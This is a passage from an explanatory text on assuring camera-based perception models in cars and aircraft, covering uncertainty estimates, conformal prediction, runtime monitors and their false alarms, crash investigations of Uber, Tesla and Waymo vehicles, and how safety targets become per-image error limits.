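Developers can also train several networks on the same data with different random seeds and measure how much they disagree. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) describes a typical ensemble of five networks. Suppose five networks estimate the distance to a pedestrian as 40, 41, 39, 40 and 40 m. The standard deviation is 0.6 m. For an unfamiliar figure, they might estimate 25, 48, 33, 60 and 39 m. The average only changes from 40 to 41 m, but the standard deviation rises to 12 m, so the system should place little trust in the average.

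Ensembles take about five times as much computing, and their members can make the same mistakes. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiment, any two ResNet-50 networks agreed on half of ObjectNet's images, but each was right on only 26%, so they must have given the same wrong answer on at least 24%. Hodge and colleagues consider ensembles and similar approximations insufficient for most safety-critical uses at run time.

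### Conformal prediction

None of these scores comes with a guarantee. Conformal prediction adds one by replacing a single answer with a range or a set of answers that contains the truth at a chosen rate. For 90% coverage of a pedestrian's distance, the usual procedure is as follows:

1. Fix the model and collect n new labelled examples, called the calibration set.
2. Calculate the model's error on each and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
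3. Take the error at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, and call it q.
4. For each new image, report the model's estimate plus or minus q.

With 99 calibration examples, q is the 90th smallest error. If q is 1.8 m and the model estimates 40 m, the reported range is 38.2 to 41.8 m.

The guarantee follows from a simple argument about ranks. If the new example comes from the same distribution as the calibration examples, its error is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among all 100 errors. It is therefore among the smallest 90 with probability 90%. In general, for an accepted failure rate α,

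P(truth lies in the range) ≥ 1 − α

This holds for any model, however bad, because a worse model gets a wider range. For a classifier, the error can be one minus the probability it assigns to the correct class. If q is 0.7, the answer includes every class with a probability of at least 0.3. If the classifier assigns an image probabilities of 0.55 for pedestrian, 0.38 for cyclist and 0.07 for post, the answer is "pedestrian or cyclist", and the planner can prepare for both.

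The 90% is an average over images and over possible calibration sets. If one pedestrian in eight is a child, coverage of 91% for adults and 83% for children still averages 90%. With only 99 calibration examples, a particular system's true coverage could by chance be anywhere between about 83% and 95%. For 99.9% coverage, the developer needs at least 999 examples, because with fewer the required position lies beyond the end of the list. As with test sets, neighbouring video frames do not count as separate examples.

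The rank argument no longer holds when the data shift. Suppose the calibration images were all clear, and the 1.8 m margin covers 90% of clear images but only 60% of foggy ones. If a tenth of the images in operation show fog, overall coverage falls to 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 60% = 87%, but coverage in fog is still only 60%. The reported range is no wider in fog, so it does not reflect the lower coverage. Importance weighting can correct the coverage, but not for conditions missing from the calibration set.

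### Checking the output against known geometry

In aviation, something about the correct answer is often known in advance. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) uses the known shape of the runway to check a model that locates the runway's corners. The method comes from satellite navigation, where receivers use it to find faulty signals.

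The model outputs a position and a standard deviation for each corner coordinate. Software then finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four predicted corners, and compares each predicted corner with where that position and orientation would place it. It divides the difference in each coordinate by the predicted standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up. Four corners give eight coordinates, while position and orientation have six unknowns, so two degrees of freedom remain. If the model's standard deviations are right, the total follows a chi-squared distribution and exceeds 13.8 in only 0.1% of normal images. At 30 images a second, this would cause a false alarm every 33 seconds on average.

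The best version of the model had a mean error of 0.5 pixels, but the researchers tested the check on a simpler version with an error of 0.8 pixels. They shifted the far end of the runway by 184 m in that version's predictions, and the faulty cases separated clearly from the normal ones. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one kind and size of error. The researchers also chose their validation images at random, so some runways probably appear in both training and validation. Dario and colleagues, who used an image collection of the same name, kept each runway on one side of the split.

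Errors that are consistent with one another can pass the check. If the model places all four corners slightly too far left, the mismatch is close to zero because a camera turned slightly to the right would produce the same picture. The check also depends on the predicted standard deviations, which may be wrong for unfamiliar images. Values that are too small cause extra false alarms, while values that are too large let real errors go unnoticed.

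### False alarms and the cost of a fallback

Suppose one input in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a monitor catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs but also flags 5% of familiar ones. Out of 10,000 inputs, it raises on average

1 × 0.95 = 0.95 true alarms

9,999 × 0.05 = 499.95 false alarms

That is about 526 false alarms for each true one. At ten frames a second, the car would get a false alarm every two seconds. To reach one false alarm per true alarm, the monitor would have to flag fewer than one familiar input in 10,000.

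Whatever causes a false alarm in one frame will often cause false alarms in the next two. Requiring three flagged frames in a row therefore reduces false alarms less than it would if the frames were independent, in which case the rate would fall from 5% to 0.05³, or about 0.01%. A car at 70 km/h also travels almost 4 m while the system waits for the two extra frames.

Whether the monitor makes the system safer depends on what the system does after an alarm. For the monitor to improve safety in this example, acting on an unfamiliar input has to be more than 500 times as harmful as the fallback. If the model misreads only one unfamiliar input in five, acting on a misread input has to be about 2,600 times as harmful as the fallback.

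When a driver-assistance system receives an unfamiliar input, it can do nothing and leave the driver in charge. SMIRK runs two checks before braking, one of which is for unfamiliar images. This check uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign that the image is unfamiliar. If the check flags an image, SMIRK does not brake. This can prevent ghost braking, but a false alarm can also stop SMIRK from braking for a real pedestrian, and the check does not help with pedestrians the detector missed.

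After an alarm, a driverless car has to slow down or stop, and it may be hit from behind if it stops in a motorway lane for no visible reason. An aircraft cannot stop, but its crew can switch to another landing aid or climb away for a second attempt, which takes time and fuel. They have fewer options if the alarm comes late, since an airliner flying a normal approach at 70 m/s is about eight seconds from touching down when it is 30 m above the runway. Hodge and colleagues add that frequent false alarms lead operators to distrust the monitor.

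A graded response can be less disruptive than an all-or-nothing fallback, which Yun and Azizan note can come too late. Their controller widens its safety margin as uncertainty grows. To set the margin, they remove examples with unusual uncertainty scores from familiar data, then find the largest ratio of the model's error to the score. If that ratio is three, a score of 0.5 m gives a margin of 1.5 m. The method kept a small simulated car and a four-legged robot safe on unfamiliar sensor data, but it assumes that the ratio also holds for such data, which cannot be verified using familiar data alone.

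### When unfamiliar inputs can be detected

Better monitors would raise fewer false alarms, but there are limits to how far they can improve. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines when an algorithm trained only on familiar data can learn to detect unfamiliar data. It defines detection as learnable if, as the training data grow, the detector's error approaches the lowest that its family of models can achieve, for every kind of unfamiliar data in a given set.

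No algorithm can reliably recognise unfamiliar inputs if it must work in every possible situation. The main obstacle is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can look alike. Suppose a blurred shape in the distance could be a cyclist, which the model knows, or someone on an electric scooter, which it does not. The detector should accept such shapes if 1% of them are scooters and reject them if 99% are. The training data contain no scooters, so they give no information about that share, and any rule learned from them will be badly wrong in one of the two cases.

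Detection can fail even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap. Fang and colleagues prove that, in this case, fully connected networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that meeting it guarantees little for any real amount of data. The results are more favourable when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should not expect one method to work everywhere, and that detection may be impossible when the two kinds of image are similar.

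A longer paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024), gives similar impossibility results for commonly used performance measures. However, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that several negative results become positive if the amount of training data needed may vary from case to case. This guarantee is weaker because a developer who does not know which case applies cannot tell when the data are sufficient.

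Extra information can also help a system recognise unfamiliar inputs. Hodge and colleagues describe a test in which CLIP, given only the names of the unfamiliar classes, detected with over 90% accuracy unfamiliar images that closely resembled familiar ones. A developer can use this method only for objects that someone has thought to name, such as scooters.

### Catching errors instead of novelty

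Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not make a system safe, because models also make errors on familiar ones. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) report a network that correctly classified 93.7% of the original CIFAR-10 test images and 80.4% of moderately brightened ones. Suppose a system receives 1,000 of each, and a perfect novelty detector rejects every brightened image. The detector stops 196 errors but also discards 804 correct answers, and it lets through the 63 errors on the original images, about a quarter of the total.

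Guérin and colleagues conclude that developers should judge a monitor by whether it rejects wrong outputs and accepts right ones. They tested six monitors in 54 combinations of data set and network, and found that good scores for detecting novelty can give a false impression of safety and cannot be used to pick the monitor that best catches errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses the same standard and notes that even the training data often contain images the model gets wrong.

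This also deals with novelty that does not matter. Hodge and colleagues mention a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling is unfamiliar, but it does not affect the robot's ability to avoid obstacles, so an alarm would serve no purpose.

Dario and colleagues applied this standard to a runway detector, using 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not used in its training. They counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway, drew the box around it too inaccurately or added a false box. An ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle. An input monitor checked four image properties, such as brightness and saturation, and a third monitor checked the detector's internal values. The first three columns of figures are percentages of all images, and the last is calculated from them.

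| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images. The errors they caught made up 9.7% of all images, compared with the 8.2% that rejecting the same share at random would have caught. Predictions on the images that passed were only slightly more reliable than on the full set, and most of that improvement came from the monitor of internal values.

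The input monitor was far more useful on damaged images. With strong random noise, the detector failed on 82% of images. The input monitor rejected every image, while the monitor of internal values caught few of the errors. But with a moderate blur like frosted glass, the detector failed on 39% of images and each monitor caught less than a sixth of the failures. The researchers say the monitors reject too many images for safety-critical systems. Their input monitor was deliberately simple, so better ones may do well enough, but a developer would have to show this with labelled errors from the actual model.

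### Monitoring a fleet after release

Data from a fleet can reveal changes that data from a single vehicle could not. Engineers can compare this month's images with the development data, using a measure such as brightness or distance in feature space. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, one of the methods Hodge and colleagues list, finds the largest difference between the cumulative distributions of two samples. With 10,000 independent images in each sample, a difference of about two percentage points is statistically significant. The comparison can detect slow changes, such as a clouding lens or new street lighting, as well as sudden ones.

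With a million images in each sample, a difference of 0.2 points is enough, and many changes that small will be harmless. Engineers therefore have to check whether the model's error has risen, usually by labelling new images. If it has, Hodge and colleagues say engineers may need to retrain the model and its monitor, and update the ODD and the safety case. Some fleet monitors, such as Tesla's detector of degraded cameras, check for one known problem instead.

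Engineers can use alarms from individual vehicles to choose which images to label, but false alarms are a problem here too. Suppose 10,000 cars, with the same monitor as before, each drive for an hour a day and record ten frames a second. Together they produce 360 million frames a day, of which 36,000 are unfamiliar. The monitor flags about 34,200 of these, along with 18 million familiar frames. If engineers inspect 1,000 flagged frames at random, they should find about two unfamiliar ones.

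The 1,800 unfamiliar frames that the monitor misses are much harder to find because they are mixed in with 342 million other unflagged frames. Engineers would have to inspect about 190,000 at random to find one. They can narrow the search with other evidence, such as a driver braking suddenly, a radar echo with no matching camera detection, or a pedestrian whom the detector first reports at 15 m but should have reported at 60 m. All of this evidence depends on a driver or sensor having detected the person. If a pedestrian steps back onto the pavement before anyone brakes, and no sensor reports them, the engineers have no reason to look at those frames.

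## What have failures of deployed road vehicles shown?

After a crash, investigators can use a car's recorded data to work out whether the car failed to perceive something or perceived it but responded badly. One of the most detailed reconstructions is of the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

### Uber and a pedestrian away from a crossing

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental automated driving system was travelling at about 44 mph when a woman pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent accident investigator, describes the resulting crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The road was dry and lit, the system reported no sensor failures, and Uber allowed tests on city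 streets at night, so the conditions were within the system's ODD.

Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 m away. The software could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
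| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The wrong labels did so much harm because the software used them to predict where objects would go. Each time an object's label changed, the software left the object's earlier positions out of the prediction. It treated an "other" object as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. The woman's successive positions would have shown that she was walking towards the car's path, even with the wrong labels.

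Correctly labelling the person as a pedestrian might not have been enough either, because the NTSB found that the design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The software could predict such a crossing from a person's speed, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

Uber had also restricted the braking. The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back the brakes for one second, a delay Uber had added to guard against false alarms. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision within set limits on the braking force and how quickly it built up. Braking within those limits could not prevent the collision, so the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving.

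Within those limits, the car needed about 42 m to stop. It was about 50 m from the woman when the software first labelled her a bicycle, so a correct prediction at that moment could have prevented the crash.

The safety operator in the driver's seat was looking down at a phone until about a second before impact. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

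Perception, prediction, braking and supervision all failed in this case. A held-out test of the perception model could have counted the misclassifications, but it would not have shown how the prediction software used them. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it, and to brake hard even when braking could only soften the impact.

### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

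Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system, so the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. It detects the road ahead using only cameras. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a runtime monitor meant to detect when the cameras' view is impaired and warn the driver.

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. Its summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine incidents, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions,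 and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

NHTSA's account therefore points to failures of both perception and monitoring. The driver was meant to be the fallback, but a warning moments before impact leaves almost no time to react. In this document, NHTSA says the evidence raises concerns but does not declare a defect.

Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it, though it would not necessarily have prevented them. The fatal crash probably prompted the update, so the nine incidents do not reliably show how it would perform on new cases, and even among these nine it would have made no difference to six.

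The number of crashes is uncertain too. NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting. Calculating a crash rate for glare, fog and dust would also require knowing how far the cars drove in those conditions.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which covers 3,203,754 vehicles according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. NHTSA (2026) says in its opening document that it will examine which vehicles have the update, how well the update detects poor visibility, and what warnings it gives. Electrek reports that NHTSA typically finishes such an analysis within 18 months, which would be by September 2027, and then either closes the case or pushes for a recall.

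### Waymo and flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo driverless taxi came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio, Texas. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with NHTSA in May, Waymo said the car had detected flood water that might be impassable and had driven on at reduced speed. The company recalled 3,791 vehicles because, on faster roads, they might slow down for such water without stopping.

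Perception worked at least partly in this case, and the clearest failure was the decision to keep driving. It is unclear from the filing whether the software also misjudged the water's depth.

Waymo responded the same day by restricting where and when its cars could drive, using weather-related controls and map changes. This narrowed the ODD while Waymo worked on a permanent remedy. On 11 May, NHTSA (2026) noted that the remedy was still under development and required Waymo to file an amended report describing it.

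Nine days later, another empty Waymo car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta (Claims Journal, *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods*, 2026). Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that its flood measures were already in place, but that the storm had flooded the city before forecasters issued a flash flood advisory. It is unclear whether this car failed to detect the water or detected it and drove on.

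The restrictions depended partly on such alerts, which are only indirect evidence of water on a particular road. For example, a burst water main can flood a street in dry weather, and Waymo did not answer when the newspaper asked how a car would respond to that. A fallback manoeuvre can also lead a car into the hazard it is meant to avoid. One passenger told the newspaper that her taxi first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety into a flooded church car park.

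Waymo paused service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Austin, Dallas and Houston because of flood risk, according to Carscoops' *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Can't Stop Diving Into Floods*. A pause removes the immediate risk but does not improve the software. In Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, called the pause responsible in the short term but said that a taxi service eventually has to work in bad weather.

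### Waymo and stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. In Austin, Texas, one passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

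Waymo traced the behaviour to a rule meant to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The rule already existed, but a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software then sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car on. The failure was in prediction and decision-making, since the cars had already detected the buses and begun to yield.

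Waymo updated its cars between 5 and 17 November, then formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. It had identified 12 citations related to the behaviour. Austin's school district had counted 20 by 1 December, and told CBS News (2025) that the latest came after the update. Either Waymo's list was incomplete or some violations had another cause.

An incident on 12 January 2026 shows that the same violation can have another cause. In *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the NTSB describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin in clear daylight. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Michigan, who wrongly answered "No". The car then drove past while the stop arms were still out. The new software might have removed the original fault entirely and still not prevented this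 violation. The prompt suggests that the system had low confidence in identifying the bus or its signals, but the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether an earlier remedy was adequate. Most of the school bus incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. NHTSA also intends to identify the causes of the later incidents, as Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) reports.

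### Checking a fix on new cases

Engineers usually start testing a fix by replaying the incidents that led to it. As with any reused test set, success on these incidents is weak evidence that the vehicle will handle the next bus correctly. Engineers also need to test the fix on incidents they held back while designing it, and on new ones that vary the traffic, the light, the type of bus and the remote assistant's answer.

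Road data after the release provide a further check, but they accumulate slowly. Waymo's 12 citations came within 51 days, or about one every four days. By the rule of three, 13 days without a citation would show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen below that level. Showing that it had fallen to a tenth of that level would take about 127 days without a citation. These figures treat the old rate as exact and assume that the cars keep encountering stopped buses as often as before.

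By the same calculation, Waymo's more recent record is encouraging. The period from the start of April to 9 November 2026 lasted 222 days, or about 145 excluding an eleven-week summer holiday. If Waymo received no citations in that time, that would support roughly a tenfold reduction. But citations cover only violations that someone recorded and the authorities acted on, and the software may have changed again during those months. Violations also continued after the November 2025 update, so the record cannot show that the update was sufficient.

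Waymo has also had to repair how its cars handle freeway construction zones more than once. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in April 2026 in which cars in Phoenix did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes to improve how the cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo attributed this to the cars failing to recognise the zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

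The next, broader remedy improved recognition of construction zones, changed the priorities and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. All the driverless vehicles had it by 29 June. In November, Waymo announced another recall because its cars might enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving. California had already barred them from its freeways after a series of construction-zone incidents, and Waymo halted freeway service across the country, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026).

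Despite these incidents, the June software could have prevented many entries into construction zones while still failing in some layouts. To measure any improvement, Waymo would need to know how often its cars encountered closed lanes before and after the change, and how often they responded correctly.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo's published safety record is much better than that of human drivers. According to NPR, the company reports 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians in the cities where it operates, and two independent analyses support the claim that its cars are safer. Waymo also told CBS News that its cars had a fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers. According to NHTSA (2025), Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about 2 million a week that autumn.

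Such a percentage is more precise when it is based on more crashes. If human drivers would have injured pedestrians in 24 crashes over the same distance and the automated fleet did so in two, the reduction is 92%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 70% to 99%. With 240 expected crashes and 20 actual ones, the reduction is the same, but the interval narrows to between 87% and 95%. Deaths are so rare that even 100 million miles of driving can't give a precise figure for them.

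The human benchmark also has to cover the same driving conditions as the fleet. If a company suspends service during floods, its record contains few flood miles, while human drivers may still be on the road. The comparison is fair only if the human figures exclude floods too. Drivers choose when to switch on a driver-assistance system such as Tesla's, and they may prevent crashes that the system would have caused. The system's crash rate therefore reflects how the driver and the software perform together, and it would look too low if the company missed some crashes.

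A fleet can have an excellent average and still fail repeatedly in one condition. Suppose human drivers have 1,000 injury crashes over a certain distance, one of them on a flooded road. An automated fleet has ten crashes on flooded roads over the same distance, but only a fifth as many as human drivers everywhere else. Its total is

999 × 0.2 + 10 ≈ 210

The overall reduction in crashes is 79%, compared with 80% if the fleet had done as well in floods as in other conditions, so a tenfold increase in flood crashes barely changes the average.

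Some failures do not affect crash rates. Waymo's recall covered vehicles passing stopped school buses. The company reported no collisions from this behaviour, so comparing crash rates would not have revealed the problem. Such violations are still a warning, because a child could step out in front of the vehicle.

Human drivers pass stopped school buses too. Six vehicles went past the bus in the January incident, and only one was Waymo's. Waymo's cars may break this law less often than people do. But a software mistake can recur across a fleet, unlike one driver's mistake. In its recall filings for the school-bus, flood and construction-zone faults, Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect.

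Waymo's first 100 million miles also came before the August 2025 release that made its cars drive past stopped buses, so the problem could not have appeared in them. For driving after the release, exposure to this failure should be measured in encounters with stopped buses rather than miles. Twelve violations would be 1.2% of 1,000 encounters but 0.012% of 100,000, and the same mileage could include either number of encounters.

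## How does a safety target become a requirement on the model?

To turn a tolerable rate of harm into a permitted error rate for a perception model, engineers work out how often the system meets a dangerous situation and what happens when the model gets it wrong:

harm per hour = encounters per hour × chance of missing an encounter × chance that a miss causes harm

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an emergency braking system may fail to prevent at most one collision per million hours, and drivers avoid nine out of ten collisions by braking themselves. The system can then miss a pedestrian at most once per 100,000 hours. If a pedestrian is in the car's path once every 100 hours, this happens 1,000 times in 100,000 hours, so the system may miss at most one pedestrian in 1,000.

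The permitted miss rate depends as much on the driver and the road as on the target. If drivers come to rely on the system and avoid only half of the collisions, the limit tightens to one miss in 5,000. If the car drives in a city centre where pedestrians step out ten times as often, it tightens by another factor of ten.

Each hazard needs its own limit. Every image the detector examines is an opportunity for ghost braking. SMIRK's requirements allow false positives in 0.1% of images, which would be 36 an hour if the detector examined ten images every second. The limit is workable only because the detector doesn't run until the radar has found an object on a collision course.

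### From encounters to images

A camera records many images of each pedestrian. Suppose the system in the example brakes if it detects the pedestrian in any of three frames, and the detector misses 5% of pedestrians per frame. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all three frames is

0.05³ = 0.0125%

If the model misses a pedestrian in 5% of frames and the misses are independent, the probability of missing the pedestrian in all three frames is 0.0125%. This is an eighth of the permitted 0.1%, so the system passes. If the misses are fully correlated, a pedestrian missed in one frame is missed in all three, so the miss rate stays at 5%, which is fifty times the limit.

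Even a little correlation between misses in different frames can push the system's miss rate over the limit. If the detector misses one pedestrian in 500 in every frame of an encounter, perhaps because of dark clothing, the system misses at least 0.2% of encounters, twice the limit.

Developers therefore have to count whole encounters. By the rule of three, about 3,000 independent encounters without a miss would show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below one in 1,000. Collecting that many on the road would take 300,000 hours, so most would have to be staged or simulated.

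Pai derives a requirement in this way for an aircraft system that uses a camera to look for No Entry signs while the aircraft taxis, and alerts the crew. An earlier safety assessment had classed a faulty alert as a minor failure, acceptable at most once in 1,000 flight hours. Engineers divide such a target among components with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes. This division allows the sign detector a 0.02% chance of missing a sign per taxi operation.

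At the top taxiing speed of 30 knots, the pilot's three-second reaction and the braking take up about 66 m. The system has to detect signs from at most 85 m away, which leaves about 1.2 seconds. It collects 12 images and confirms a sign if the model detects one in at least six of them. It therefore misses a sign only if the model fails on seven or more. For a miss rate p per image, and independent misses, the chance of this is

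P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result reaches the 0.02% target when p is 12.4%. Pai makes this the highest permitted generalisation error and sets a stricter limit of 10% for the test, at which the system would miss one sign in 20,000. Taking half the difference between the two limits as the margin of error, with a 0.1% chance of being wrong, Hoeffding's inequality gives a test set of 26,393 independent images.

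A model that fails on one image in ten can meet a target of one failure in 5,000, but only if its failures are independent. Pai acknowledges that failures on successive images of the same sign are not independent, and defends the assumption only for setting requirements. Engineers would still have to verify the system on real image sequences.

This defence works only if the target for whole signs is verified as well as the limit per image. If misses were fully correlated across images of the same sign, a model that just met the 10% limit would miss one sign in ten, 500 times the target. Showing directly that the system misses fewer than one sign in 5,000 would take about 15,000 independent encounters with signs, without a miss. The derivation also leaves out false alarms, and Pai says this omission makes the current requirements too optimistic.

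Kaindl and Kramer's proposal, described earlier, works in the opposite direction. It starts with an upper limit on the trained model's error, adds the chance that the computer running it breaks down, and derives a hazard rate. If that rate was too high, engineers would add training data, especially unusual cases and near misses, and try again. Kaindl and Kramer warn that hand-picked additions may make the data unlike what the model encounters in use, which would invalidate the limit. They also suggest modelling a Californian highway and an old Italian city separately, much as engineers use different failure rates for hardware at different temperatures.

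### Testing by condition

Developers can apply that idea to the whole operational design domain (ODD) by dividing it into cells, such as "night, rain", and testing each one. As in the earlier fog example, the overall miss rate is a weighted average, here using each cell's share of encounters. In this illustrative example, the limit is again 0.1%:

| Cell | Share of encounters | Miss rate | Contribution |
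|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 60% | 0.02% | 0.012% |
| Day, rain | 15% | 0.05% | 0.0075% |
| Night, dry | 20% | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| Night, rain | 5% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| All | 100% | | 0.0995% |

The system narrowly passes, although it misses pedestrians on rainy nights at eight times the permitted average rate. Each condition's share has to be a share of pedestrian encounters rather than driving time, because a quiet road at night may have few pedestrians per hour.

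Developers can also set a limit for each cell, but this requires much more testing. If they spread 3,000 encounters over the cells in proportion to exposure, only 150 fall on rainy nights. If the model misses none of those 150, developers can conclude only that its miss rate on rainy nights is below about 2%. To show a miss rate below one in 1,000 in every cell, they need 3,000 encounters in each.

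The number of cells grows quickly as conditions are added. Borg and colleagues divided SMIRK's scenarios by the pedestrian's starting position, distance, appearance, speed and direction, and by the car's speed. With three to six values for each, there were 2,430 combinations. At 3,000 encounters per combination, they would need 7.3 million encounters for just one type of road in clear daylight. Covering five kinds of weather, four levels of light and six types of road would multiply the number of cells by 120 and bring the total to about 875 million encounters.

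The developers reduced the 2,430 combinations to 25 test scenarios with pairwise testing, which is meant to include every pair of values at least once. This finds faults that depend on one or two conditions, but may miss a fault that depends on three, such as one that occurs only when a child runs in from the left. It also gives little information about failure rates, since each scenario is a single trial.

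The 25 scenarios do not cover every pair of appearance and direction, because six appearances and five directions make 30 pairs and each scenario can cover only one. In only one scenario in the published list does a pedestrian move straight towards the car, and that scenario ended in one of SMIRK's two collisions.

A grid of cells also includes combinations that never occur, and experts may not know which ones those are. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the ODD from recorded conditions instead, such as an aircraft's combinations of altitude and speed. A new condition x gets a score between 0 and 1 for its closeness to each of the N recorded conditions, and the scores are combined as

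α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

For example, scores of 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.8. The condition counts as inside the ODD if α reaches a threshold. The researchers set this threshold by conformal prediction so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of valid conditions. If engineers know certain conditions are outside the ODD, the algorithm reduces the reach of nearby records until those conditions score low enough.

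A simple boundary drawn around all the records would also enclose the gaps between them. Such a boundary accepted 55% of test points in a region the researchers had deliberately excluded, while their method accepted 4%. They also tried the method on two aircraft collision-avoidance systems whose ODDs they already knew. More than 99% of the conditions it accepted were valid. But the recordings missed large parts of both ODDs, and with the threshold set to exclude 10% of recorded conditions, the method recognised only 59% of all valid conditions for one system and 46% for the other.

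Christensen and colleagues stress that their method shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. The resulting ODD includes dangerous conditions that were recorded and omits valid ones that were not. The method also covers only the variables that someone chose to measure. It can help engineers decide which cells to test, but they still need other evidence that the list of conditions is complete.

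### Assurance cases and AMLAS

The calculations above depend on claims that no single test can establish, for example that engineers have found all the hazards and that the test encounters resemble real ones. An assurance case, which some road-vehicle standards require, puts these claims into a structured argument. The argument starts with a main claim, such as "the pedestrian detector meets its safety requirements throughout the ODD". Engineers divide this into smaller claims until they can support each one with evidence, such as a test report, and they record their assumptions.

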